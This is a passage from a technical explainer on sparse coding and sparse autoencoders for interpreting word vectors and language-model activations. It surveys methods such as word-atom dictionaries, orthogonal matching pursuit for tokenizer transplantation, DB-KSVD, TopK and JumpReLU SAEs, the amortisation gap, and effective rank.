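Methods such as word2vec and FastText learn one vector for each word from the words that appear near it. Like a token embedding, a word vector doesn't depend on context, and its individual numbers are hard to interpret. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) pointed out that such vectors look nothing like the representations in most linguistic theories of word meaning, which sort words into classes. They used sparse coding with a learned dictionary to turn word vectors into sparse vectors, optionally with only zeros and ones as entries.

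Faruqui and colleagues used a word intrusion test to find out whether people could interpret the atoms. Participants see five words, four of which have large weights on the same atom, and have to pick out the fifth. This is easy if the four have something obvious in common. The sparse vectors were more interpretable than the originals by this measure.

In another early application, *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li et al., 2016) treated the vector of an ambiguous word as a sparse sum of vectors for its senses. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen et al., 2021) illustrates the idea with "apple", which it writes as 0.22 "mobile&IT", 0.16 "fruit", 0.11 "organism", 0.09 "dessert" and 0.42 "other". The example shows why the method is appealing, although the largest weight is on "other", which is not a specific sense.

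Learned atoms have to be inspected one by one to decide what each stands for. Adly Templeton avoided this step by using the vectors of known words as atoms, first in a 2020 undergraduate thesis, *Inherently Interpretable Sparse Word Embeddings through Sparse Coding*, and then in *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2021). The dictionary consisted of the FastText vectors of 3,000 common nouns, verbs and adjectives, plus 11 atoms for grammatical properties such as being capitalized or a plural noun. Templeton then used FISTA to compute a sparse code for each of the 30,000 most frequent words.

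The largest weights for "carbon" include 0.79 on "nitrogen", 0.3 on "fossil" and 0.13 on "wood". "Tornado" has weights of 0.72 on "hurricane", 0.28 on "typhoon" and 0.23 on "tractor", with smaller weights on "flattened" (positive) and "opium" (negative). The largest weight for the surname "Coulson" is 0.85 on "hacking", presumably because of Andy Coulson, the British newspaper editor convicted over phone hacking. This link to "hacking" reflects the news articles FastText was trained on, and it would be hard to find by looking at the 300 numbers of the original vector.

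In Templeton's word intrusion test, where guessing would give 20% accuracy, participants found the odd word 31% of the time for the original FastText dimensions, 77% for codes computed with Faruqui and colleagues' method, and 80% for the word-atom codes. The difference between 77% and 80% is within the margin of error. When participants also saw the word that served as the atom, their accuracy rose to 84%.

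The 3,000 word atoms are vectors in 300 dimensions, so they are linearly dependent. Templeton uses the L1 penalty to select among the possible codes for each vector, but warns that similar vectors can get very different codes. Results on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" suggest that this is a real problem. Adding and subtracting the original vectors solves 88% of the analogies. With codes averaging 127 active atoms, the same arithmetic solves 83% on vectors rebuilt from the codes, but only 50% on the codes themselves. The codes therefore keep most of the information, but arithmetic works less well on them. With about 20 active atoms, the rebuilt vectors solve 33% and the codes 20%.

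A logistic regression classified the sentiment of film reviews more accurately from the denser codes (87.5%) than from the original vectors (85.4%). Its largest coefficients on the codes were for atoms such as "dreadful", "horrible" and "fabulous".

Learned atoms have a related problem with redundancy. Templeton mentions that Zhang and colleagues, who learned atoms for word2vec vectors in 2019, had to use clustering to remove near-duplicates.

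### Tokens as sums of other tokens

*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Goddard and Fernandes Neto, 2025) uses the relationships between token embeddings to give a model the vocabulary of another model, the donor, without training. This is difficult because the model has no embeddings for the tokens that are new to it.

Orthogonal matching pursuit can add tokens from a donor model to another model's vocabulary. For each new token, it approximates the donor's embedding as a weighted sum of the donor's embeddings of tokens that both models have. Applying the same weights to the other model's embeddings of those shared tokens gives the new token's embedding. This works to the extent that the two sets of embeddings have roughly the same shape, up to a rotation.

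They list ten tokens from the vocabulary of the language model Qwen 2.5 together with their sums, each using eight other tokens. One of the ten is 营利, Chinese for "profit-making":

| Token in the sum | Weight | Possible connection |
|---|---|---|
| " purpos" | 0.147 | Start of "purpose" |
| "-profit" | 0.141 | Same meaning |
| " lucrative" | 0.130 | Similar meaning |
| ".ylim" | 0.127 | None: a plotting command that sets the range of an axis |
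| "莉" | 0.124 | Contains the character 利 and has the same pronunciation |
| "-selling" | 0.106 | Related meaning |
| ".Windows" | 0.097 | None: a fragment of computer code |
| "营" | 0.095 | First character of the token |

The plotting command ".ylim" has a larger weight than the token's own first character. A greedy method picks the atom that best matches the residual, and after the first few picks the residual may no longer correspond to any particular meaning. With a large vocabulary, some token will match it by chance. Among 110,000 random directions in 1,536 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.11 with it, similar to the weights of ".ylim" and ".Windows". Real embeddings aren't random, but weights of this size are weak evidence that the tokens are related.

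The small weights also suggest that the sum is a poor approximation. If all the embeddings had the same length and the eight tokens had an average cosine of 0.27 with one another, as Luisto found for GPT-2's embeddings, the sum would account for only about a third of the squared length of 营利. Each token embedding can be expressed exactly in terms of enough others, but eight are probably far too few here.

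Even rough sums helped in one experiment. Goddard and Fernandes Neto gave Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, the vocabulary of Llama 3, which shares about 54% of its tokens with the original vocabulary. Before the change, the model scored 64.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Afterward, it scored 62.2% when each new token got a sum of 64 token embeddings, 59.4% when every new token got the average embedding, and 58.5% when every new token got a vector of zeros. It also predicted Wikipedia text better with the sums than with the average embedding or zeros.

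A second experiment, from Qwen to a small Llama model, is less informative. The vocabularies overlapped by 86%, and MMLU scores were nearly the same whether the new tokens' embeddings were sums of 8 token embeddings, sums of 256, or zeros.

In both experiments, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell by more than 70%. Goddard and Fernandes Neto attribute this to a mismatch in how the models split numbers, since Llama 3 has tokens for three-digit groups and the other two models have tokens only for single digits. When they repeated the procedure with two models that both use single digits, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 78.0%. That supports their explanation, but the average embedding did slightly better, at 79.0%, so the sums themselves don't explain the smaller drop.

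### Stored activations as atoms

Templeton's idea of using existing vectors as atoms also works for activations. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) builds a dictionary by going through a model's activations and coding each one by matching pursuit with the atoms collected so far. If the squared error is above a threshold, the activation is added to the dictionary, so a lower threshold gives more atoms.

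The method doesn't use gradient descent, so it takes little compute. Building a dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 small took 8 minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. Leask and colleagues needed only about a million activations, and they built dictionaries for the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

Each atom is labeled with the text and token that produced it. In a dictionary of 17,939 atoms for the 70-billion-parameter model, one atom came from the token "surprising" and responded most strongly to words about surprise. But labels can mislead, because the activation at a token contains information about the context as well as the word, and you can't tell from the label which of them the atom responds to. Another atom came from the token "a", and its strongest responses were to passages about helping students with homework, the topic of the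 text it came from.

If activations are sums of several features, an atom copied from an activation is also such a sum, and nothing in the method separates the features. Leask and colleagues tested how well the models predict text when the reconstructions replace the activations. On two Pythia models, the method generally did better than the original type of SAE, which uses a ReLU and an L1 penalty, but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B it did substantially worse than SAEs. Leask and colleagues don't recommend it as a general replacement for SAEs, but suggest it for very large models and for studies that need many dictionaries.

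### One dictionary for all the layers of BERT

Yun and colleagues were early to apply sparse coding to transformer activations. They learned one dictionary for the 768-dimensional activations of all 12 layers of BERT-base, reasoning that whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream should still be present in later layers.

They required the weights to be non-negative. Each round of training used FISTA, with λ = 0.27, to compute the weights for 200 activations, then improved the dictionary with a single gradient-based step. They gave frequent words less influence so that very common ones, such as "the", would not dominate the training. After 200,000 rounds, which took about two days on one graphics card, they looked at the inputs that gave each atom its largest weights.

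Averaging an atom's 1,000 largest weights at each layer shows where in the network it matters. Atoms whose average peaks in the early layers and then slowly declines mostly stand for one meaning of one word. For example, the atom for "left" responds to all senses of the word in BERT's input embeddings, but by layer 4 its strongest responses are all to the verb, as in "he left the house".

Yun and colleagues tested this atom on a collection of texts in which linguists had marked the part of speech of every word. The atom's weight at layer 4, a single number from an unsupervised method, distinguished the verb "left" from other uses of the word with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%. The comparison favours the atom, because the researchers chose it for this word and fitted a classifier to it, while the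 trained BERT has to label every word.

Atoms that peak after layer 6 tend to stand for patterns in phrases or sentences. For several of them, Yun and colleagues counted how many of the 200 strongest responses at each layer fit the pattern:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion in parentheses, as in "56 inches (140 cm)" | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
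| Institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| List of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| African names | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They also edited texts to test one of these atoms, which responds to several adjectives in a row. Its weight was 9.5 for a phrase from a music review. Replacing the phrase's adjectives with other enthusiastic ones gave 9.2, with negative ones 8.2, and with neutral ones such as "natural" and "electronic" 6.2. The weight was 0 for an unrelated sentence. The drop from 9.5 to 6.2 suggests that the atom responds to evaluative language as well as grammar.

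A third group of atoms depends on longer stretches of text. One atom responds when a passage repeats itself, whatever the words, and another responds to the opening of a biography. The layer averages don't distinguish this group from the phrase patterns, so the researchers sorted the atoms by hand.

Most of this evidence comes from each atom's strongest responses, and even those are not always consistent. Yun and colleagues label one atom as the noun "light", in the sense of what makes things visible, but its top examples include one that mentions a light-brown Volkswagen, which they call a rare exception. The results show that some atoms track recognizable properties of text, including ones nobody had thought to look for, but not what the smaller weights mean or whether BERT uses these directions.

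### K-SVD at the scale of a language model

Yun and colleagues needed two days for a model with 768 dimensions, and standard K-SVD is much slower. Valentin and colleagues estimate that standard K-SVD would take over 30 days to learn 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million activations of Gemma-2-2B with k = 20. Their version, DB-KSVD, takes about 8 minutes on a machine with 128 processor threads. "DB" stands for "double-batch", because the method processes both the atoms and the data in batches.

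Computing the dot products between all pairs of atoms in advance speeds up the coding step the most. When matching pursuit subtracts a multiple of an atom from the residual, the residual's dot product with every other atom falls by the same multiple of the two atoms' dot product. The method can look up that dot product instead of multiplying the residual by the whole dictionary again.

Standard K-SVD updates atoms one at a time. DB-KSVD updates as many atoms at once as there are processor threads, then shares the results before starting on the next group. This changes the algorithm slightly, but Valentin and colleagues found that it converges almost as quickly. They also avoid computing a full singular value decomposition for each atom, since only the first singular vector is needed. They process the activations in batches of 65,536, so the dictionary improves many times during one pass through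 the data. After about 1.3 million activations, the reconstruction error had mostly stopped falling.

Some atoms in these dictionaries, such as "red" and "scarlet", are almost parallel, so matching pursuit can easily confuse them. In the 4,096-atom dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, coherence was highest for small k.

To reduce coherence, Valentin and colleagues learn the dictionary in stages, an idea they took from Matryoshka SAEs. They divide the 4,096 atoms into groups of 256, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, and give each group an equal share of the k active atoms. With k = 20, the method codes each activation with 4 atoms from the first group, then updates that group. It repeats this for each later group, using only the residual left by the groups before it. Little of that residual lies in the direction of an earlier atom, so a later atom that copied it would explain little. Learning in stages lowered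 coherence significantly, but dictionaries with 16,384 atoms were relatively incoherent even without it.

### How DB-KSVD compares with sparse autoencoders

Valentin and colleagues compared their dictionaries with several types of SAE on six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests:

- **Loss recovered:** how well the language model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations.
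- **Autointerpretability:** how well a short description of an atom captures when it is active.
- **Sparse probing:** how well a few atoms predict a known concept.
- **Absorption:** how well the dictionary separates concepts that are distinct but often occur together.
- **Spurious correlation removal:** whether removing selected atoms can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue.
- **Attribute-value entanglement:** whether one attribute of a thing, such as a city's country, can change without affecting its other attributes.

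On Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD beat the original ReLU SAE on everything except autointerpretability and one of the sparse probing tests. It roughly matched the newer SAEs, except on autointerpretability. Learning in stages improved autointerpretability and absorption, but slightly worsened loss recovered and spurious correlation removal. With 16,384 atoms, learning in stages no longer helped autointerpretability much, while both versions of DB-KSVD did much better on absorption than almost all the SAEs. The results on Pythia-160M were similar for the five measures with SAE scores for comparison.

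They also ran a comparison on DINOv2, a family of image models, in which matching pursuit computed the codes for both kinds of dictionary. Any difference therefore comes from the atoms and not from the SAE's encoder. With 4,096 atoms and k = 32, the scores were:

| Measure | SAE, 384 dimensions | DB-KSVD, 384 dimensions | SAE, 768 dimensions | DB-KSVD, 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.812 | 0.875 | 0.794 | 0.817 |
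| Probing with a single atom | 0.915 | 0.851 | 0.932 | 0.893 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.723 | 0.817 | 0.797 | 0.802 |

DB-KSVD reconstructs the activations better, but the best single SAE atom detects a given image category better. When the probe can use five atoms, the two methods are nearly equal in the 768-dimensional model, at 0.972 for the SAE and 0.969 for DB-KSVD. Both dictionaries contain the information, but DB-KSVD spreads it over more atoms. This may be because about half of the weights in its codes are negative, compared with about 5% for the SAE, so one atom may represent two concepts, one for each sign.

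Valentin and colleagues conclude that SAEs find strong solutions to the dictionary learning problem, and suggest that both methods may be close to the theoretical limit. Similar scores from two such different methods make a serious failure of SAE training less likely. But both methods optimize for sparse codes with a small reconstruction error. If that goal favours atoms that differ from the model's features, better optimization won't help, and both methods could miss those features despite their similar scores. Similar average scores also don't show that the two methods learn the same atoms, and the probing results suggest that the atoms differ.

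Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic chose SAEs for language models in 2023 partly because SAEs handle very large datasets, an argument that DB-KSVD has weakened. They also worried, in a passage the Stanford AI Lab post quotes, that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself can't access. As described earlier, L1 minimization can recover codes that a linear readout can't. SAEBench mostly tests whether the atoms are useful and understandable to people, so a good score there doesn't show that the model can read the same features.

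## Sparse autoencoders and the cost of a one-step encoder

FISTA and matching pursuit run a new search for every activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead computes the whole code in one step, using an encoder trained together with the dictionary. The single step makes SAEs fast enough for billions of activations, but their codes can be worse than the ones a search would find with the same dictionary.

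### One activation's path through the network

An SAE computes the code z and the reconstruction x̂ as follows:

z = σ(W(x − s) + β)

x̂ = Dz + s

The encoder matrix W has one row for each atom. The dot product of that row with the activation is a first estimate of how much of the atom is present. The sparsifier σ sets most of these estimates to zero. The decoder D is the dictionary. The vector s is a learned shift that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end, and β has one learned offset for each atom.

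Suppose an SAE has the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), encoder rows equal to its atoms, a shift of (1, 1) and offsets of zero. Its sparsifier keeps only the largest reading. The activation (4, 5) then goes through four steps:

1. Subtracting the shift leaves (3, 4).
2. The dot products with the three encoder rows are 3, 4 and 5.
3. The sparsifier keeps the 5, so the code is (0, 0, 5).
4. The decoder multiplies the third atom by 5, which gives (3, 4), and adds the shift to get (4, 5).

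The reconstruction is exact in this example, but not in practice. Training adjusts W, D, s and β in small steps to reduce a loss. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives this loss in a form that covers the main types of SAE. It is the squared reconstruction error, plus λ times a sparsity penalty, plus an optional term that discourages dead atoms.

### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The three main types differ in how they make the code sparse:

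| Type | What the sparsifier does | Sparsity penalty | Active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | ReLU: sets negative readings to zero | Sum of the weights (L1) | Varies by activation |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest readings | None | Always k |
| JumpReLU | Keeps readings above a learned threshold for each atom | Number of active atoms (L0) | Varies by activation |

The L1 penalty makes weights too small, as it does in FISTA. With the loss above, the weight of a single atom comes out λ/2 too low, or zero if it should have been λ/2 or less.

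ReLU has a similar problem with its offsets. In the example above, offsets of −3 and −4 would set the first two atoms' weights to zero and leave the code (0, 0, 5). But the SAE would also subtract 3 and 4 from those weights whenever the atoms did belong in the code. JumpReLU avoids this because its threshold only decides whether an atom is active, so a reading of 5 with a threshold of 4.5 stays 5.

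JumpReLU is harder to train. A small change in the encoder usually leaves the number of active atoms the same, so the penalty has no slope for training to follow. Training therefore uses an artificial slope near the threshold, a method called a straight-through estimator.

TopK needs no penalty, but it gives every activation the same number of atoms. With k = 40, an activation made of 10 features and one made of 100 both get 40 atoms. The BatchTopK variant fixes only the average number of atoms per activation across a batch. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost identically, and L1 SAEs were usually worse, but L1 SAEs recovered the feature directions best when the features' strengths varied a lot.

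### From invented features to language models

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tested whether an L1 SAE could recover features they had invented. They published the results in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They chose 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and added up about five of them at a time, with random strengths. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

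An SAE's score was the average, over all true directions, of each direction's highest cosine similarity to any atom. With a penalty between about 0.03 and 0.3, the SAE recovered the directions almost completely, even when it had up to eight times as many atoms as there were features. When the penalty was too low, the SAE still reconstructed the data well but learned the wrong directions, so low reconstruction error is not enough to show that an SAE has found the features.

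The results on a language model with 31 million parameters were weaker. Since nobody knew the true directions, the researchers looked for signs that had accompanied success on the artificial data, such as agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. But those dictionaries often contained quite different atoms. Conjecture also very tentatively estimated that the model had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing that number, because many people read too much into it, and said he strongly suspected the SAEs had not trained for long enough. He also listed the shrinkage of weights as an unsolved problem.

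Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained L1 SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They used the same directions for the encoder rows and the atoms, which halves the memory needed.

They measured interpretability by having a language model describe an atom from texts that activate it, then predict the atom's weights on other texts from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual weights. Among the first five atoms in one dictionary, the best score was 0.57, for an atom that responds to the number 5 and more weakly to some names and nouns. The worst was −0.11, for an atom described as "actions performed by a subject or object". In early layers, the atoms scored much higher on average than the model's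 own coordinates, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. In layer 4, one of those methods, independent component analysis, did about as well as the SAE, and in the last layer the SAE had almost no advantage.

Cunningham and colleagues also changed activations to test whether the atoms affect the model's output, which interpretability scores alone can't show. They had Pythia-410M complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the context makes "Bob" the right answer. They then replaced some atoms' weights with those from the same sentence with a different name in place of Bob. This moved the model's predictions toward the other name with fewer changes than editing principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. They also removed an atom that responds to apostrophes, which mainly made the model less likely to predict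 "s" as the next token.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) decomposed the activations of a one-layer transformer's 512 neurons, which compute a ReLU between the attention layer and the output. The neurons were hard to interpret. One responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activations, and found that more data made the atoms seem sharper and easier to interpret. They also liked that an SAE encoder has nearly the same form as the layer it describes, a linear map followed by a ReLU, so the two should have similar power to separate features.

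Dictionaries have since grown much larger. In 2024, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million atoms on activations from GPT-4, and Anthropic trained one with 34 million on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet.

### What one linear step can't do

In the earlier example, "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), so an activation that is 2 times "cat" plus 1 times "happy" is (2.6, 0.8). If the encoder rows equal the atoms, interference raises the readings from 2 and 1 to 2.6 and 2.2. The two probes from that example would give the right weights if used as encoder rows, but only while no third atom is active. With three active atoms, each atom's row would have to be perpendicular to the other two atoms, which is impossible in two dimensions if those two point in different directions. The right row for an atom therefore depends on which other atoms are active, but a one-step encoder has only one row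 per atom.

An iterative method can start with the same readings and correct them. The cosine between "cat" and "happy" is 0.6, so in each round it takes the original reading for each atom and subtracts 0.6 times the other atom's latest weight:

| Round | "cat" | "happy" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2.22 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 2.08 | 1.16 |
| Limit | 2 | 1 |

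A one-step encoder stops after the first round. Better rows and offsets often help, but sometimes no choice of them works. This happens with the atoms a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8) when only one is active at a time. A ReLU encoder has to keep c inactive on every positive multiple of a or b, so the row for c can't have a positive dot product with a or b, and c's offset can't be positive. But c is 0.6a + 0.8b, so the row can't have a positive dot product with c either, and c never becomes active. The same argument applies to JumpReLU.

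A TopK encoder with k = 1 handles this case because it compares the readings with one another, and c has the largest reading for any multiple of c. A TopK encoder can still fail when two atoms are active. Take the three axes in three dimensions and add (1, 1, 1)/√3 as a fourth atom. As shown earlier, two-atom codes with non-negative weights are unique in this dictionary. The code for (1.1, 1, 0) uses the first two axes, but if the encoder rows equal the atoms, the readings are 1.1, 1, 0 and 1.21. With k = 2, the SAE picks the first and fourth atoms.

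The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the code that a full search would find for the same activation and dictionary. "Amortisation" refers to solving the problem once, during training, so that each later activation takes little computation to encode. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), FISTA typically takes 100 to 300 iterations, whereas an SAE takes a single pass.

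They also put numbers into the formulas that Garg and colleagues compare, setting the unknown constants to one. For a million features with 100 active, a search needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout needs about 20,000. A transformer with 4,096 dimensions falls between the two, although the true constants could change these numbers a lot.

An encoder can also fail on combinations of features that were missing from its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues built a small example with three features in two dimensions, in which the first and third never occurred together during training. With an extra layer, the encoder recovered the features almost perfectly for combinations from training, but it assigned every activation from the new combination to one of the old ones. A search with the right dictionary doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on which combinations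 were common in training.

### Whether to blame the encoder or the dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used artificial data to test whether SAE errors come mainly from the encoder, and concluded that the dictionary is the bottleneck because its atoms point in the wrong directions. They trained several types of SAE, kept the dictionaries and computed new codes with a search algorithm called FISTA. They scored the codes by their correlation with the true feature strengths, with 1 as a perfect score. The SAEs' own codes scored about 0.15 to 0.4, and FISTA on the same dictionaries did about as well. When FISTA also computed the codes during dictionary learning, the score rose to between 0.75 and 0.95. With the true dictionary, FISTA's score was nearly perfect.

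Some other results fit this conclusion less well. With 5,000 features and a better-chosen penalty, FISTA raised the score of some SAE dictionaries from 0.25 to 0.4. The TopK SAE is a bigger exception. With 100 features, its atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, and its dictionary supported a score of about 0.87. Yet in an experiment on the amount of training data, also with 100 features, the TopK SAE's own codes scored only 0.35 to 0.45. The two experiments may have used different settings, but the low scores seem to come from the encoder rather than the dictionary.

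Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, got a very different result by changing the encoder before training. Their encoder repeats its step five times and uses a learned matrix to let active atoms change the readings of others, much like the corrections in the table above. On artificial data with random feature directions, this reduced the reconstruction error from 0.318 to 0.001. Separately trained SAEs also chose almost the same active atoms, with an overlap of 0.997, compared with 0.487 for the one-step version.

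The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Barin-Pacela and colleagues | Nelson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 50 to 10,000 | 4,096 |
| Active at once | 10 in the main tests | 40 |
| Feature strengths | Between 0 and 1 | Positive or negative |
| Training samples | 5,000 in the encoder test | About 82 million |
| When the better method replaces the encoder | After training | Before training |
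| What the score measures | Match with the true features | Match between separately trained SAEs |

The amount of training data matters a great deal. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' data, each feature is active only about ten times when there are 5,000 features and 5,000 samples, compared with about 800,000 times in Nelson and colleagues' data. It is unsurprising that SAEs learn poor dictionaries from so few examples, but too little data can't be the whole explanation. With only 100 features, the SAEs remained poor even with 100,000 samples, while dictionary learning with FISTA scored about 0.98 with 1,000 samples.

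The timing of the change probably explains more. An SAE learns its atoms from the codes its encoder produces, so a poor encoder during training can lead to a poor dictionary. That dictionary can then limit the codes after training, even if a better search replaces the encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' results support this, since using FISTA throughout training gave much better atoms, at least with up to about 1,000 features. With 10,000, that method also dropped to about 0.3.

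Nelson and colleagues also tried a better search after training, applying orthogonal matching pursuit to the dictionaries of one-step SAEs. This raised the overlap between runs from 0.487 to 0.914 for SAEs that allowed negative weights, but only from 0.113 to 0.172 for ordinary TopK SAEs. Ordinary TopK SAEs can't use negative weights, although half of the feature strengths in the data were negative, and their dictionaries differed a lot from run to run. The two studies agree that a better search helps much only when the dictionary is good.

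The five-step encoder's success may not carry over to language models. The artificial data had no noise, and the SAE had exactly as many atoms as features. On activations from Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder reduced the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, but separately trained five-step SAEs agreed with each other less than one-step SAEs did. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw a similar trade-off on their artificial data, where SAEs with a matching pursuit encoder had the best reconstructions but recovered the true features poorly. Those SAEs had only 4,096 atoms for 16,384 features, which is probably closer to the situation in a language model. When the dictionary has too few atoms, a more powerful encoder can reduce the error by using overlapping atoms to imitate the missing features.

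Their benchmark also suggests that a single linear step can detect most features well. They trained a logistic regression, which is a linear map with a threshold, to detect each of the 4,096 most common features. These classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. A one-step encoder could have detected the features much better than the SAEs did, although the classifiers learned from labels that the SAEs didn't have. The comparison covers only whether a feature is present, not how strong it is.

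Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested dictionary learning with FISTA on Gemma-2-2B. They trained classifiers on the codes for eight sets of texts, such as reviews and news articles. The average accuracy was 95.8% with FISTA, 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with the original activations. FISTA beat the SAE on all eight sets. The two methods differ in both the dictionary and the codes, so FISTA's advantage could come from either or both. The experiment also didn't test new combinations of features, where the researchers expect one-step encoders to do worst.

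### The geometry that each encoder assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that an SAE's encoder determines which concepts it can find. With ReLU or JumpReLU, an atom is active for all activations on one side of a flat boundary. It can therefore match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. This is why a ReLU encoder can't isolate c = (0.6, 0.8) in the example above. Any straight line with all the positive multiples of c on one side also has some multiples of a or b on that side.

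In a TopK SAE, the region also depends on the readings of the other atoms, so its shape can be more complicated. Hindupur and colleagues describe it as a union of pyramids, which suits concepts that differ in direction. But fixing k also amounts to assuming that every concept needs the same number of atoms. Days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, need at least two dimensions, while a concept such as truth may need only one.

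They tested both assumptions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had atoms that identified an outer cluster perfectly. For a cluster closer to the origin, which no straight line could separate from the rest, their F1 scores stayed at or below 0.5. Another test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU used more atoms for the larger clusters.

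Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE without these two limits, called SpaDE. It computes the distance from the activation to a learned point for each atom, instead of a dot product. It then turns these distances into non-negative weights that add up to 1, giving the nearest points the largest weights. Most of the weights can be zero. SpaDE identified both kinds of cluster in the two-dimensional test perfectly. In both DINOv2, an image model, and a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its atoms matched single categories better than those of the other SAEs tested.

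These tests favour SpaDE because they use categories that exclude one another. A word in the grammar has one part of speech, and an image in the test belongs to one class. The sparse coding model assumes that several features are active at once and that their directions add up. SpaDE's weights always sum to 1, so its code can't double when an activation doubles. The DINOv2 experiment also used only 200 atoms for 768-dimensional activations, so the dictionary wasn't overcomplete. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on mutually exclusive concepts and don't present SpaDE as the best SAE for every purpose. Their tests still show that SAEs can miss a concept because of its shape, even when the concept is easy to see in the data.

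## Activations that fill only part of their space, and atoms that never fire

Linear dependence can affect the activations as well as the atoms. If the third number of every three-dimensional activation were the sum of the first two, all the activations would lie in one plane. Real activations rarely follow an exact rule like this, but in some parts of a transformer they vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. SAEs trained on such activations can end up with mostly dead atoms, which no input activates.

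### Effective rank

To see how many directions the activations use, you subtract their average and compute a singular value decomposition. This gives d perpendicular directions, each with a singular value proportional to the standard deviation of the activations along it. Counting the nonzero singular values doesn't help much, because real data vary at least slightly in almost every direction. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a measure that doesn't have to be a whole number. It divides each singular value σ by their sum to get shares p₁, …, p_d, and then computes

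effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

The sum in the exponent, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. If the singular values are 8, 4, 2 and 2, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.213, and the effective rank is 3.36. Four equal singular values would give an effective rank of 4, and a single nonzero one would give 1. Some researchers compute the shares from the variances instead, which are proportional to the squared singular values, and the same example gives 2.28. Effective ranks from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

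The figures given earlier, about 60% of the dimensions for attention outputs and 90% for the residual stream, are calculated from the singular values. Wang and colleagues also found about 90% for the outputs of MLP layers, the transformer layers that process each position separately. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the attention output has an effective rank of about 2,500 out of 4,096 dimensions.

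They also tested how many directions matter to the model's predictions. Deleting the whole output increases the loss, and they measured how much of that increase they could reverse by keeping only the directions with the largest singular values. For the attention output in that layer, keeping 39.1% of the dimensions reversed over 99% of the increase. The same recovery required 95.3% of the dimensions for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream.

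The residual stream isn't always so close to full rank. In Qwen3-8B, its effective rank on computer code was 2,000, compared with 2,410 for the attention output. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, its effective rank on general text was 990, compared with 1,122 for the attention output.

### Why attention outputs use fewer dimensions

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 per layer, and each computes 128 numbers at every position. A matrix called the output projection turns the heads' combined 4,096 numbers into the layer's output, so each head can write to at most 128 dimensions. The heads fill all 4,096 dimensions only if their subspaces don't overlap. For example, two heads that each write to a plane cover four dimensions if the planes meet only at the origin, but three if they share a line.

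Wang and colleagues attribute the low effective rank to this overlap. Their more direct evidence concerns the output projection. They split the variance of the output along each direction into two factors: how much the values from the heads vary, and how much the projection amplifies or shrinks that variation. In the least-used directions, the projection accounts for most of the decline in variance.

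These two explanations are compatible. The rows of the projection matrix are the directions the heads write to, so if the heads overlap, the matrix has to shrink some combinations of the numbers they output. But Wang and colleagues present overlap as an intuitive explanation, and their formula shows only that the heads can't fill more than 4,096 dimensions, but not how much they overlap.

### Starting the atoms where the activations vary

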